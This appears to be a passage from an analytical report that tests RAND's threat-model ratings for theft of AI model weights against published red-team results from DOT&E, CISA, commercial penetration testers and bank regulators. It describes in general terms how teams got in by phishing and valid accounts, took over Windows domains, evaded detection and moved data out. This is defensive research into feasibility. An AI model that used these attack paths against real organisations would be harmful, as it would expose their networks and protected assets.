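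These findings concern weapons. DOT&E does not employ the red teams, and the Cyber Assessment Program completed its 70-odd events in a year whose last four months came after Hegseth's order. But DOT&E plans the assessments and reports the results. If later chapters describe fewer successful attacks, the reason could be better defences, weaker red teams or fewer people looking for problems.

### What repeated testing does to a target

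DOT&E's teams explain to a network's owners how they got in, help with the repairs and come back to check them. In 2018, according to DOT&E, a major command fixed every flaw from an assessment within 60 days, and the assessors confirmed the repairs. In 2023, DOT&E wrote that commands "almost always" did better in later assessments. The Air Force's bases had improved in the same way in 1995.

Attacks remain feasible when developers leave known flaws unfixed. For one weapon system in GAO's review, the developers had corrected only 1 of the 20 flaws that an earlier test had found, and the next test team used the same flaws to take control of the system. Officials said they had worked out a solution and blamed the contractor for not applying it. In another test, the team exploited ten flaws that earlier assessments had found.

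Some of the improvement may also be specific to the test. Assessors who return to check repairs look first at the weaknesses they already know, and a new attacker may try something else. The long-stay teams still found serious flaws after ten years of short exercises, which suggests that this limitation is real.

A command that has spent years testing and fixing its defences is far above RAND's SL1, so a red team's failure there is weak evidence against a high rating. The weapons in GAO's review are less well protected than the headquarters networks and may be closer to RAND's company, though their specialised equipment makes the comparison rough.

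### What the classified results would add

DOT&E writes a classified report on each command and service it assesses, and the public chapters summarise these reports in words such as "most", "generally" and "routinely", which are consistent with a wide range of success rates. In 2023 the programme assessed nine commands and four services, and perimeter defences were effective at "most" of them. If that means 7 to 12 of the 13, the perimeter was inadequate at 1 to 6 of them, or 8 to 46 per cent. Even if we treat each assessment as one attempt and count every inadequate perimeter as a successful entry, the result could be a 1, a 2 or a 3 on RAND's scale, which puts it on either side of the threshold for requiring a defence.

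The 2025 finding is even harder to use. Access that is "harder to gain" could mean that the success rate fell from 95 to 85 per cent or from 60 to 20, or that the teams succeeded as often as before but took twice as long. A fall from 95 to 85 per cent would leave a score of 5 unchanged, but a fall from 60 to 20 would lower a score from the boundary between 3 and 4 to the boundary between 1 and 2.

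The missing details also make it impossible to compare attack vectors. The public chapters identify stolen credentials as the red teams' favourite method, but do not say how many times the teams tried each method or how often it failed. They also do not consistently separate teams that broke in from teams that started with access, or two-week exercises from six-month campaigns. The classified reports probably contain much of this information, since they cover the planning, conduct and analysis of each assessment. Although the computers DISA tested in the 1990s are no longer in use, its counts therefore remain more useful for checking a probability than anything the Pentagon has published from the newer programme.

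## Pooled results from US government assessments of critical networks

The Pentagon's test office reports most of its findings in words. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency in the Department of Homeland Security, also runs penetration tests, and it has published percentages to two decimal places that it mislabelled as success rates. Real success rates would be some of the best figures available for checking RAND's scores, but CISA's percentages are still useful once we work out what it counted.

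### Two weeks, outside and inside

CISA calls the tests Risk and Vulnerability Assessments. Organisations have to request one, so the sample consists of volunteers. According to CISA's fact sheet *Risk and Vulnerability Assessment* (2022), the service is free to public and private organisations. Places are limited, and CISA manages the queue so that no sector takes a disproportionate share. The customers are federal civilian agencies, operators of critical infrastructure, and state, local, tribal and territorial governments. CISA's own teams do the testing, and the US Coast Guard tests maritime organisations.

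The team and the customer first agree on what the test will cover. The team then spends a week attacking from outside, partly with phishing emails, and another week inside the network. CISA also runs longer covert exercises, but these assessments are short and the customer knows about them.

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes an assessment of a large health organisation in January 2023. In the first week, the team found no significant weakness in the organisation's Internet-facing systems. The team also emailed malicious files to employees, but security software blocked most of them and none of the rest connected back to the team. Twelve employees typed their passwords into a fake login page. The team could not use those passwords, because it could reach few systems from outside and the cloud accounts required a second proof of identity.

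The team began the second week with a connection to the internal network but no account. Weak passwords and careless settings let it take control of the organisation's domain, the system that manages its Windows accounts and computers, by four separate routes. A fifth route, through a software flaw publicly known since 2017, led to sensitive information.

RAND's average technology company also uses multifactor authentication, so the failed phishing attack is relevant to its ratings. But CISA added that its procedures at the time excluded some known ways to bypass the kind of authentication the organisation used, and a criminal would not have been bound by those procedures. The results from the second week are evidence only about insiders and intruders who already have a connection.

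If a team has five people, a full assessment takes 10 person-weeks and the outside attack takes five. The outside attack therefore takes slightly less labour than RAND assumes for a lone professional (OC2), and a small fraction of what it assumes for a crime syndicate (OC3). However, the assessors are experienced specialists who do not have to build their tools from scratch.

### How CISA codes the findings

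Assessors match their actions to entries in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that the non-profit MITRE maintains. ATT&CK groups these methods, or "techniques", under 14 "tactics", which are aims such as getting in, gaining more privileges or taking data out. The results for fiscal 2023 cover 11 of the 14 tactics.

The most important technique here is "valid accounts", which means logging in with a real account. The password may be an unchanged factory default, or one that the team guessed or stole. The account may also belong to a former employee. One account can appear under several tactics because the team may use it to get in, stay in, gain privileges and avoid notice.

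The coding of initial access is also loose. CISA's list of initial-access techniques for 2023 includes password cracking, which usually requires files that an attacker obtains after entry, and process injection, which hides malicious code inside a program on a machine the attacker already controls. Some of the recorded entries therefore probably come from the week of testing that began inside the network. If so, an assessment like the one at the health organisation, where the outside attack failed, could still add successes to the initial-access figures.

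### The yearly results

The published series begins with 44 assessments in fiscal 2019. From 2020, CISA has issued a written analysis along with each year's chart.

| Fiscal year | Assessments | Most common way in | Next most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 37 | Phishing links, 49% | Valid accounts and flaws in public-facing applications, 11.8% each |
| 2021 | 112 | Valid accounts, 51.5% | Phishing links, 36.0% |
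| 2022 | 121 | Valid accounts, more than half | Phishing links |
| 2023 | 143 or 145 | Valid accounts, 41.3% | Phishing links, 26.3% |

In October 2025, CISA's *Cyber Assessments* web page still listed the 2023 edition, published in September 2024, as the latest. CISA does not appear to have published results for 2024 or 2025.

CISA's written analysis (CISA 2024) and its announcement both give 143 assessments for 2023, while its chart gives 145. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion here. The mix of organisations matters more. Greig, in *Stolen account info still chief risk for federal agencies*, reports that all 143 tests were on federal civilian agencies, but the written analysis also lists infrastructure operators and state and local governments. It does not break down the total by type of organisation, so readers cannot separate the results for a federal department from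 those for a water company.

The share for valid accounts rose from 11.8 per cent in 2020 to 51.5 per cent in 2021. Organisations are unlikely to have become that much more careless with passwords in a year. The sample tripled, and the way entries were classified may also have changed. CISA (2021) attributed many of the 2020 entries to insecure software development, such as passwords written into a program's code, but CISA (2022) described valid accounts as old employee accounts and default administrator accounts.

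### Why the percentages are not success rates

On the chart CISA's *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results*, a note defines each percentage as "the success rate for that technique across 145 RVA assessments". For initial access, the percentages are:

41.28 + 26.30 + 9.48 + 6.42 + 6.12 + 4.89 + 2.75 + 2.77 = 100.01

The last figure combines five rare techniques, and the extra hundredth comes from rounding. The percentages for staying in the network and for collecting data add up to 100.00, and those for taking data out add up to 99.98. The percentages are therefore shares of the successes that CISA recorded. Success rates would not have to add up to 100. If phishing worked at 60 per cent of organisations and default passwords at 70 per cent, the sum would be 130.

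The 2021 chart, CISA's *FY21 RVA Results*, has the same problem. Its initial-access figures add up to exactly 100.0 per cent, yet according to a note on the chart, testers used valid accounts to gain initial access in 51.5 per cent of the year's assessments. That share is impossible with 112 assessments, because 57 would be 50.9 per cent and 58 would be 51.8 per cent.

A share of successes leaves out the failures, so it cannot be turned into a breach rate. Suppose testers try phishing and default passwords at each of 100 organisations:

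| Invented case | Phishing works at | Default passwords work at | Phishing's share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak defences | 50 | 75 | 40% |
| Strong defences | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Weak defences, but fewer default passwords | 50 | 25 | 67% |

Phishing would score 3 on RAND's scale against weak defences and 1 against strong defences, but its share in CISA's chart would be 40 per cent in both cases. In the last case, phishing works just as often as in the first, but its share is higher because the other method works less often.

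CISA warns on its page *Risk and Vulnerability Assessments* that the data are not "a rigorous statistical representation" of American organisations, because the sample is limited. Even a much larger sample, reported in the same way, would not give a success rate.

The written analyses are more careful than the charts, though not consistently. CISA's 2023 analysis correctly states that valid accounts were responsible for 41 per cent "of successful attempts". The 2021 analysis uses similar wording for valid accounts, but then states that phishing links "were successful 36 percent of the time", which wrongly presents their share of successful attempts as a success rate.

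Journalists went further and applied the figures to real attackers. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, wrote of the 2022 results that more than half of all cyberattacks on government agencies and critical infrastructure organisations involved valid accounts. Cybersecurity Dive reported that attackers used valid accounts in two out of five successful intrusions into critical infrastructure in 2023. GAO had made a similar mistake with DISA's 65 per cent, but that figure, unlike these, was a success rate.

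### Working back to the counts

CISA reports its percentages precisely enough for readers to work out the underlying counts. If the rarest techniques on the 2023 chart each succeeded once, 327 is the only total number of successes that fits all the initial-access percentages. The same method gives 136 successes for 2021.

| Initial access | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments | 112 | 143 |
| Recorded successes | 136 | 327 |
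| Successes with valid accounts | 70 | 135 |
| Share of all successes | 51.5% | 41.3% |
| Per 100 assessments | 63 | 94 |
| Successes with phishing links | 49 | 86 |
| Share of all successes | 36.0% | 26.3% |
| Per 100 assessments | 44 | 60 |

Testers recorded about 50% more successes per assessment with valid accounts and over a third more with phishing links. Both methods' shares of all successes fell because successes with other techniques grew faster. The shares are not success rates, so their fall does not show that either method became less effective. The higher counts do not prove that organisations became easier to enter, since the teams may have recorded their work more thoroughly.

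The counts also set an upper limit on how many organisations each technique worked against. A technique with 49 recorded successes worked at 49 organisations at most, and possibly far fewer, because a team can succeed several times at the same organisation. Phishing links therefore got testers into at most 44 per cent of the organisations they assessed in 2021 and at most 60 per cent in 2023. The limit for valid accounts in 2023 is 94 per cent, which is too high to be informative.

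The most informative limit is for flaws in public-facing applications, such as websites. These accounted for 3 of the 136 successes in 2021, so this route worked at no more than 3 of 112 organisations, or under 3 per cent. Even if only half the assessments included a serious attempt, the rate would be below 6 per cent. That suggests a score of 1 for a small team with about a week to look for such flaws. The evidence from other years is weaker. The limit was 16 per cent in 2020, if the same reconstruction is right, and could have been as high as 22 per cent in 2023, which would just reach a score of 2. These limits assume that CISA recorded every success and coded it correctly. It could, for example, have coded a default password on a website as a valid account.

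A week is also much less time than RAND allows an OC3 group. The latest of these tests took place in September 2023, so they are a poor guide to what an attacker could find today using AI agents to search for flaws.

### Two percentages that do count organisations

According to the 2023 analysis, the Coast Guard found default passwords at 94.4 per cent of the maritime organisations it assessed. In 89 per cent of its assessments, the team got into domain administrator accounts by cracking password hashes, the scrambled form in which computers store passwords. These accounts control an organisation's entire Windows network.

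The 89 per cent is a real success rate and would score 5 on RAND's scale, but the sample may be very small. The smallest number of assessments that fits both percentages is 18, with default passwords at 17 organisations and successful cracking at 16. At that sample size, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 65 to 99 per cent, so a score of 4 is also possible.

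The rate also covers only the cracking of password hashes, which testers must first obtain. They probably did so in most cases during the week inside the network. Almost all the organisations had default passwords, so they are probably worse defended than RAND's average technology company. The figure supports a high rating for password cracking by an attacker who is already inside an ordinary, poorly maintained network, but it doesn't show that outsiders break into nine out of ten organisations.

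### What small teams use

The shares are good evidence of which methods the assessors relied on. Valid accounts and phishing links made up 88 per cent of the recorded entries in 2021 and 68 per cent in 2023. Phishing of all kinds accounted for roughly 40 per cent of the 2023 entries, about the same as valid accounts. Cybersecurity Dive reported that flaws in public-facing applications accounted for 1 per cent in 2022.

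Once inside, the teams kept using valid accounts, which were the leading way to gain more privileges in 2020, 2021 and 2023, with 38 to 47 per cent of the successes. To move between computers, the teams most often used stolen password hashes without cracking them, and this method's share stayed between 27 and 30 per cent in those years. CISA concluded from the 2020 results that the methods for breaking into American infrastructure had not changed drastically over time, and it noted in each analysis that many organisations had the same weaknesses.

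Advanced or unusual methods rarely appear. Of the 327 entries in 2023, one involved added hardware, one involved infected removable media, and three involved abuse of a trusted partner's access. This shows that small teams can often do without such methods, not that the methods fail. The assessors look for the "easiest and most opportunistic" way in and do not imitate a particular attacker. They have only two weeks, so they have little reason to plant a device if a default password works, and no opportunity to corrupt a supplier. The rarity of hardware attacks here is therefore no reason to lower RAND's scores for them.

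The teams also made little effort to take data out. The 2023 percentages for that stage are consistent with 123 recorded successes, fewer than one per assessment, and CISA says its assessors do not want to remove large amounts of data. These assessments barely tested whether an attacker could copy out very large files without being stopped, which stealing model weights would require.

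## Covert red-team campaigns described step by step

CISA pools the results of its two-week assessments, so they don't show how any single attack unfolded. The agency's red team also runs campaigns that last for months without the defenders' knowledge, and it has published step-by-step accounts of five of them. Three appeared in 2023 and 2024, and the other two in a joint report in August 2026.

The accounts include many of the failed attempts. They also show that reaching an organisation's best-protected asset can be much harder than getting into the organisation. Someone stealing model weights would usually have to do both, because a careful developer keeps the weights in an inner enclave, a part of the network with stricter controls.

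A few people at the target organisation, whom CISA calls trusted agents, know about the test and can tell the team which sensitive systems to aim for. In two of the campaigns, the team followed the covert phase with 13 deliberately noisy events to see whether the defenders would react.

### A mature organisation with many sites

In 2022 the red team spent three months testing a large infrastructure organisation with sites across the United States. CISA (2023) called the organisation's security "mature", with some justification. The organisation regularly commissioned or ran attacks on its own systems and fixed the weaknesses they found. The red team could not find an easily exploitable weakness in more than three million Internet addresses, so it turned to phishing.

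The team sent tailored emails to seven employees and exchanged messages with some of them before inviting them to an online meeting. Two of the seven ran the team's file, which gave the team access to a workstation at each of two sites. From those workstations, the team learned which ordinary users had administrator rights on a particular server, and it phished them too. One of them ran the file. The server was badly configured, and the team used it to take over the organisation's Windows domain. The team could then forge credentials and move between sites.

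The team collected the scrambled passwords of 610 service accounts, which programs use to log in, but could not crack any. It also found no useful passwords on shared drives. CISA credits both defensive strengths with slowing the team down.

The trusted agents had asked the team to enter two sensitive servers. The team gained full control of three workstations connected to them but did not enter either server. At one server, the team tried a likely password, but the login failed for reasons it never discovered, and a request for a second proof of identity blocked another attempt. The team planned to enter the other server through an administrator's workstation it already controlled, but the covert phase ended before it could try.

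CISA considered this plan "seemingly viable". This judgement is more credible than the claim after Eligible Receiver that the team could have taken down the power grid, because here the team was one step away. But it is still a forecast, and a similar approach to the other server failed.

The defenders noticed nothing during the covert phase. Ten of the 13 staged events also drew no reaction, including the transfer of one gigabyte of mock sensitive data out of the network. In the other three, staff isolated a machine that was collecting information about the network, antivirus software deleted a well-known malicious file, and four employees reported fake ransomware. CISA's summary is therefore slightly too harsh in suggesting that the organisation missed even the staged events.

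The protection around the two servers held for three months, but detection failed almost completely. An undetected intruder does not have to leave after three months, so the result is evidence that the servers could resist for that long, but much weaker evidence that they could resist indefinitely.

### A federal agency without warning

CISA (2024) reported in July of that year on a red-team campaign against a large federal civilian agency. The team set out to imitate a foreign state's hackers. The campaign lasted about eight months in 2023, and the team worked covertly for five of them and openly with the defenders for the other three. The law allows CISA to look for weaknesses in federal systems without notice.

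The team first got in through a web server with a known flaw that the agency had left unpatched for three months. The server belonged to a group of machines running Oracle's Solaris operating system. A weak password from an old backup file opened many of these machines, and the team eventually controlled all of them.

The team could not get from there into the agency's Windows network because it had no working credentials for it. CISA thinks a real attacker could probably have continued by guessing passwords for long enough or finding stolen ones elsewhere, but the team did not demonstrate this. Instead, it phished employees who regularly dealt with the public, and one of them opened the file it sent.

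Inside the Windows network, the agency's identity-management system blocked several common ways of reusing stolen credentials. The team got around it partly by using accounts the agency had never enrolled in it. A former employee had left a file of passwords on an open shared drive, and two of the most powerful accounts in the file had kept the same password for over eight years. Using these accounts, the team escalated its access until it controlled the whole domain.

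It then confirmed that it could get into the agency's most sensitive servers. None of them had noticeable extra protection, so whoever controlled the domain also controlled them. The attack succeeded end to end, but the servers had no inner enclave of the kind that would matter for weights.

The agency's network also had trusted connections to other federal organisations. At one of these partners, the team cracked an account's password but could not move any further because the account had too few rights. The team did use it to find a more powerful account at a second partner, where they got into a machine.

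CISA describes the team as undetected for the full five months, although several staff members and some security software picked up signs of its activity. The software quarantined some of the team's tools, including the original phishing file, but staff did not always check the alerts. System administrators spent weeks looking into strange traffic from the Solaris machines but never told the security centre. The team watched them investigate and moved its tools elsewhere. When a bug in the team's software sent out 8 gigabytes of data in one afternoon, the agency's tools did not flag it.

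The agency's defenders were used to catching its own red teams, but CISA's team used different methods and avoided nearly all the alarms. This is better evidence than anything in the Pentagon's public chapters that repeated testing can prepare defenders more for their usual testers than for a new attacker.

### An operator whose defenders resisted

In an exercise that CISA (2024) reported in November, the red team attacked another infrastructure operator for about three months, starting with no knowledge of its technology. The team sent phishing messages to 13 employees, and one of them ran two malicious files, but a security product unknown to the team stopped both. The team had prepared its files only for the product it could identify from outside.

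It then searched the operator's Internet-facing systems and found a web shell, a hidden page that lets an outsider run commands on a server. The shell was probably left over from an earlier programme in which the operator invited outsiders to report flaws. The operator's security staff had warned about the server's outdated software, but management had accepted the risk.

According to CISA, the team reached several more servers within a week and controlled the Windows domain after about two weeks. It also got into six sensitive systems through a server that the operator used to manage the others.

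This time the defenders reacted, but an official notice had prompted their search. The team had reported the web shell to the operator because a criminal could have used the same hole. A real intruder would not have reported it. Once the defenders were looking, they noticed that someone was using an administrator's key at unusual times, and over several weeks they removed the team from all but four machines. To shut it out completely, they would have had to turn off a server that hundreds of systems depended on.

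Eventually the team and the trusted agents agreed that the defenders should stand down and only watch. After that, the test could show how far an unopposed intruder would get, but not whether the defenders would have stopped it. CISA does not date every step, so some of the later successes may have come after the defenders stood down.

Even then, the team could not reach the network that contained the industrial control devices. It took over administrators' workstations, hoping someone would carry one into an isolated network, but after several weeks it had received nothing from any such network and lost access to the machines. The team also got into a dashboard for monitoring the equipment, but had too little time left to explore it and found no way to the devices. It tried to crack the passwords of 115 service accounts and failed on all of them.

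### Two tests at the same time

The August 2026 report covers a government organisation and a water utility that the red team attacked at the same time, with nearly identical methods. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated CISA attack*, describes very different outcomes. At the government organisation, phishing gave the team access to several workstations. It then took control of the domain and reached sensitive systems and cloud services. Security software raised alerts, but thousands of false alarms buried them, and the team could read the security staff's email and see that nobody was responding.

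Three employees of the water utility also fell for the phishing. Its security staff isolated their machines after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. The red team tried again with help from people in the utility's IT department and failed again. The utility then gave the red team a machine with the access the team would have had if nobody had noticed the phishing.

The team used that machine to take over the domain and reach sensitive systems and the cloud. The defenders caught the team again at a server on the edge of the industrial network. The utility's internal barriers may therefore not have been much better than the government organisation's, but its defenders were faster.

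Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, describes both organisations as fully compromised. This is accurate about what the team eventually controlled but misleading as evidence of feasibility, because the team got that far at the utility only after being given a way in. WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) more fairly calls the utility's results "encouraging".

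### From a foothold to the protected asset

The three earlier campaigns are easier to compare because the team had to find its own way in each time.

| Step | Many-site organisation, 2022 | Federal agency, 2023 | Operator, reported in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Two of seven people in the first round | Worked | Failed against 13 people |
| Internet-facing systems | No easy weakness found | Worked, but did not lead to the Windows network | Worked, through a leftover web shell |
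| Control of the domain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive systems | Neither of the two targets | Yes, but they had no extra protection | Several, but not the industrial devices |
| Defenders' response in the covert phase | None | Scattered and ineffective | Removed most of the team's access after a notice |

The team got in and took over the domain at all three organisations. When one way in failed, it tried another, so a failed phishing campaign made little difference to the result. Once the team controlled the domain, its success depended on whether the asset had barriers that this control did not remove. The two servers at the many-site organisation were in separate networks, and at least one required a second proof of identity. The team found no path to the network that held the operator's control devices. The federal agency's most sensitive servers relied on the same accounts as everything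 else.

The many-site organisation is probably the best comparison for weights in an inner enclave. Industrial devices can often work with hardly any connection to the office network, but a developer that sells access to a model cannot isolate its weights to the same degree, because the machines that answer customers have to load them. People also have to administer those machines, and the team used the organisation's software for managing employees' computers to reach the workstations of people who administered the sensitive servers. Very little then stood between the team and the servers, and CISA did not establish how long the second proof of identity would have kept the team out.

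An attacker also has to get the weights out of the network, and these campaigns tested that only on a small scale. The many-site organisation did not notice one gigabyte going out. At the operator, something in the network, probably a proxy server, blocked the same amount at first. The team then got the data out in smaller pieces, but within hours the defenders had cut off the machine the team was using. At the federal agency, 8 gigabytes went out unnoticed in an afternoon. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so copying it at that rate would take 125 afternoons. An attacker could send data much faster, but at a greater risk of discovery, which none of the campaigns measured.

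RAND counts a step towards the goal as a success. Control of the domain would usually meet that standard, and the team achieved it everywhere. If only entry to the chosen servers counts, the team failed at the many-site organisation. An account that mentions only "full domain compromise" omits that failure, which would matter most to someone guarding weights.

CISA does not give the size of its teams in these reports, so the attacker's strength has to be estimated. If five to ten people worked full time, a three-month campaign would take 65 to 130 person-weeks, and the five covert months at the federal agency would take about 110 to 220. RAND's crime syndicate (OC3) has roughly 170 person-weeks. The team was therefore probably within OC3, with better skills than most gangs but no insider help. Its failure to enter two servers in three months is weak evidence against a high OC3 rating, since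 a syndicate could have kept trying.

A red team's failure to complete an attack may be weaker evidence of infeasibility now than it was in 2022. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reported that attackers were using AI-driven tools to work faster and on a larger scale, though with the same techniques as before. If a team fails because it runs out of time, a faster team might succeed.

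### Few cases, chosen for their lessons

CISA chose to publish these campaigns because it thought other defenders could learn from them, so they are not a random sample. The agency does not say how many similar campaigns it ran in the same years. Even if the three earlier campaigns were a random sample, three successes out of three would rule out only success rates below about 37 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Taking over a domain could therefore still score anywhere from 2 to 5. There are too few attempts at entering a well-protected inner system to estimate a success rate.

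CISA wrote in its November 2024 report that gaining access to the system behind the Windows domain is "not unusual" in most of its red-team work, and that defenders who can secure and monitor that system quickly are rare. This suggests that the three organisations in the published cases were not exceptionally weak, at least in protecting the domain. CISA made no similar remark about how often its teams reach the best-protected systems.

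It is uncertain whether many more such reports will follow. In March 2025, Christopher Chenoweth, a contract penetration tester for CISA, wrote that the government's cost-cutting office had cut his "entire red team" and its support staff, over 100 people, and then a second red team. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Administration Shakes Up CISA with Staff and Funding Cuts* quotes the post. CISA replied that it had only ended contracts and had not "laid off" its red team, and that its red teams were continuing "without interruption". Both accounts can be true if contractors did much of the work and CISA's own employees stayed.

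The agency also lost many of those employees. About 774 took a buyout offer in 2025, according to Axios' *Another round of layoffs hits cyber defense agency* (2025), and nearly every senior official left. The August 2026 report shows that CISA still publishes red-team results, but it doesn't show how much testing the agency can still do. A week after that report, Geller's *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* (2026) reported that the agency was ending six of its free assessments because of its workload.

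## Commercial tests, financial regulators' tests and phishing trials

Security companies sell the kind of test that CISA has provided for free, and some publish yearly statistics on their results. Financial regulators in Britain and the European Union require longer, covert tests of large banks. Employers also send fake phishing emails to their own staff. Because they know how many they sent, they can count failed attempts as well as successful ones. Few testers have published both counts since DISA did in the 1990s.

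### What testing companies report

Positive Technologies is a Russian company that sells penetration tests and security products. Its tests in 2021 and 2022 were for dozens of Russian companies.

| Tests | Clients | Entered from outside | Time to get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2020 to mid-2021 | Mostly finance, energy, government, industry and IT | 93% | Two days on average |
| 2021–2022 | Russian companies | 96% | Five days and four hours on average |
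| 2023 | IT, finance, industry, services and telecommunications, among others | 96% | One day at the fastest |

The first row comes from Positive Technologies' *Cybercriminals Can Penetrate 93% of Local Company Networks*. In all three rounds, the company concluded that an attacker starting inside could take full control of every network it tested from within.

Unlike CISA's percentages, these are real success rates, because the company also counts the clients its testers failed to enter. But the samples are small. According to Positive Technologies, the 4 per cent that testers failed to enter in 2021–2022 was a single company, so they must have attacked about 25 clients from outside. Twenty-four successes in 25 attempts give a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 80 to nearly 100 per cent. A success rate in that range would score 5 on RAND's scale, or at worst a high 4, if these clients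 resembled RAND's average technology company. The rate combines every route the testers tried, so it is not a score for any single attack vector.

The company that held out had been tested several times before and had worked hard to fix its mistakes. The testers got only as far as a buffer zone between the Internet and its internal network. Repeated testing had also improved the Air Force's bases and the Pentagon's headquarters networks.

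MSSP Alert's *Hackers Penetrate 93% of Local Company Networks, Cyber Simulation Finds* adds that the 2020–2021 results cover 45 attack scenarios, all at clients who agreed to publication, and that the testers stopped one step before any serious harm. Positive Technologies reported that attackers could bring about 71 per cent of the events its clients had called unacceptable, such as theft of money. That figure is a forecast, although the testers had only one step left to carry out.

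The company's statements about how much skill an attack takes are also forecasts, not test results. TechRadar's *Hackers can penetrate local networks in just 30 minutes* reports that in 28 external tests from 2019, testers usually needed between 30 minutes and 10 days to get into the local network, and that a hacker with basic skills could have carried out most of the attacks. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Research Reveals Only 4% of Organizations Protected Their Internal Networks Against Cyberattacks* reports the company's estimate that a low-skilled attacker could have succeeded at 63 per cent of organisations in 2023. No low-skilled attackers took part. Experts found the way in and then judged how hard it would have been for someone else, and people who have just solved a problem tend to underestimate its difficulty. Their judgement is expert opinion, like the simulated power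 attack in Eligible Receiver.

The times are better evidence. If three to five testers worked for five days, they used three to five person-weeks, less than the six weeks allotted to RAND's lone professional (OC2). The 96 per cent figure therefore somewhat supports high OC2 ratings against companies like these, although a lone attacker would rarely have a team's combined skills.

Rapid7, an American company, sells penetration tests and software for detecting intruders. Its report *Under the Hoodie* (2018) covers 268 engagements between September 2017 and June 2018, 251 of which involved live networks. Customers preferred external tests, which made up 59 per cent of the total.

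In these engagements, the company's testers gained full administrative control in 67 per cent of cases where that was within the agreed scope, according to Dark Reading's *New Report Shows Pen Testers Usually Win*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Pen Testers Abuse Configuration, Capture Creds* reports that they exploited at least one software vulnerability in 84 per cent of all engagements and at least one faulty network setting in 80 per cent. The 67 per cent figure is the most useful of these, because exploiting a single flaw may bring an attacker no closer to anything valuable. But it does not separate engagements that started outside the network from those that started inside.

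According to Rapid7's web page *Under the Hoodie*, the company's testers captured at least one credential in 53 per cent of all engagements and in 86 per cent of internal ones. These figures imply a rate for external tests of roughly 30 per cent if every other engagement was internal, or roughly 39 per cent if the 17 engagements without a live network were neither external nor internal and yielded no credentials. On either assumption, testers who started outside captured a credential less than half as often as those who started inside.

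A rate of 30 to 40 per cent is a 2 on RAND's scale, while Positive Technologies' 96 per cent is a 5. But Rapid7 and Positive Technologies measured different things. An external test for Rapid7 might cover only one web application, while Positive Technologies counted entry into a client's internal network by any available method. Rapid7's tests were also short, at an assumed average of eight to ten days each for the 206 engagements in its 2020 edition. The clients differed as well, and nobody can tell from the published figures how much of the gap each difference explains.

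Both companies profit from alarming results. The page with Rapid7's credential figures also advertises the company's detection software, and a testing firm that often failed to get in would have trouble finding customers. This incentive is a reason to distrust the headlines more than the counts. For instance, "vulnerable to external attacks" means that a team of professionals got in, though it sounds like a statement about any attacker.

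### Tests that financial regulators require

The Bank of England and the other British financial regulators have run a testing programme called CBEST since 2014. Regulators choose most of the firms, although a firm can also ask to take part. The sample therefore depends less on volunteers than the samples in CISA's assessments or the commercial series.

Each test starts with threat intelligence, meaning research into who might attack a particular firm and how. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a guide for participants, sets out the procedure:

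1. The firm and the regulator agree on the important business services to test and the computer systems behind them.
2. An accredited intelligence company spends about ten weeks learning what an outsider could find out about the firm and which attackers would plausibly target it.
3. It writes scenarios based on real attacks. The attackers' goals become "flags", such as access to a particular system.
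4. A second company tries to capture the flags on the firm's live systems, using methods that those attackers are known to use. This stage lasts about 14 weeks, including planning, and only a small control group at the firm knows about it.

The Bank wants scenarios that are probable, not just possible. Physical attacks may be out of scope, and testers stop before doing any damage. Scenario writers must always consider malicious insiders and compromised suppliers, which CISA's two-week assessments rarely cover. If the intelligence company discovers a serious vulnerability, the firm can fix it immediately, but the testers may then proceed as if it were still open.

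Testers who get stuck can also receive a "leg-up", which is information or access that lets them try the next stage. This helps them examine inner defences in limited time. But a flag captured after a leg-up shows only what an attacker could do once past the obstacle that stopped the testers.

The European Union's version is TIBER-EU, which the European Central Bank (ECB) and the EU's national central banks developed and published in May 2018, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU* page. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, now requires many institutions to undergo such tests. Banks that the ECB classes as significant must undergo one at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). Large payment companies, stock exchanges and insurers must also be tested, unless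 the authorities decide that a test is not justified.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the detailed rules. Each test needs at least three scenarios, and at most one may feature an invented future threat. The attack phase must last at least 12 weeks. An outside team must have a manager with five years' experience and at least two testers with two years' experience each.

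Three people working full time for 12 weeks would put in 36 person-weeks, six times the labour of RAND's lone professional but only about a fifth of a crime syndicate's (OC3). When a scenario calls for a state's hackers, the testers copy their methods but use far less labour than an OC4 operation. A failed test would therefore be weak evidence that a state could not get in. A test that succeeded without a leg-up would be strong evidence for high OC3 and OC4 ratings, because a large bank is probably much better protected than RAND's average company.

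### What the regulators publish

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 assessments. The testers exploited unpatched systems, weak passwords, and passwords staff had left in spreadsheets or on shared drives. Some firms gave accounts too many rights or did too little to separate critical systems from the rest of the network. Others had poorly tuned monitoring that was slow to detect intruders or missed data leaving the network. CISA's red team found most of these faults in government agencies and infrastructure companies, so they are evidently not limited to organisations with small security budgets.

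Some help desks did little or nothing to check who was calling. The NSA's team had used the same weakness in Eligible Receiver. In comments published with the findings, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre notes that the criminal group Scattered Spider has persuaded help desks to reset passwords and multi-factor authentication.

The Bank counted 469 "successful tactics" in the 2025 tests, or about 36 per test. It does not report how many tactics failed, so the figure, like CISA's shares, could come from firms that stopped half of what the testers tried or almost none of it. The Bank also does not report how many of the 13 teams captured a flag, or how many needed help to do so.

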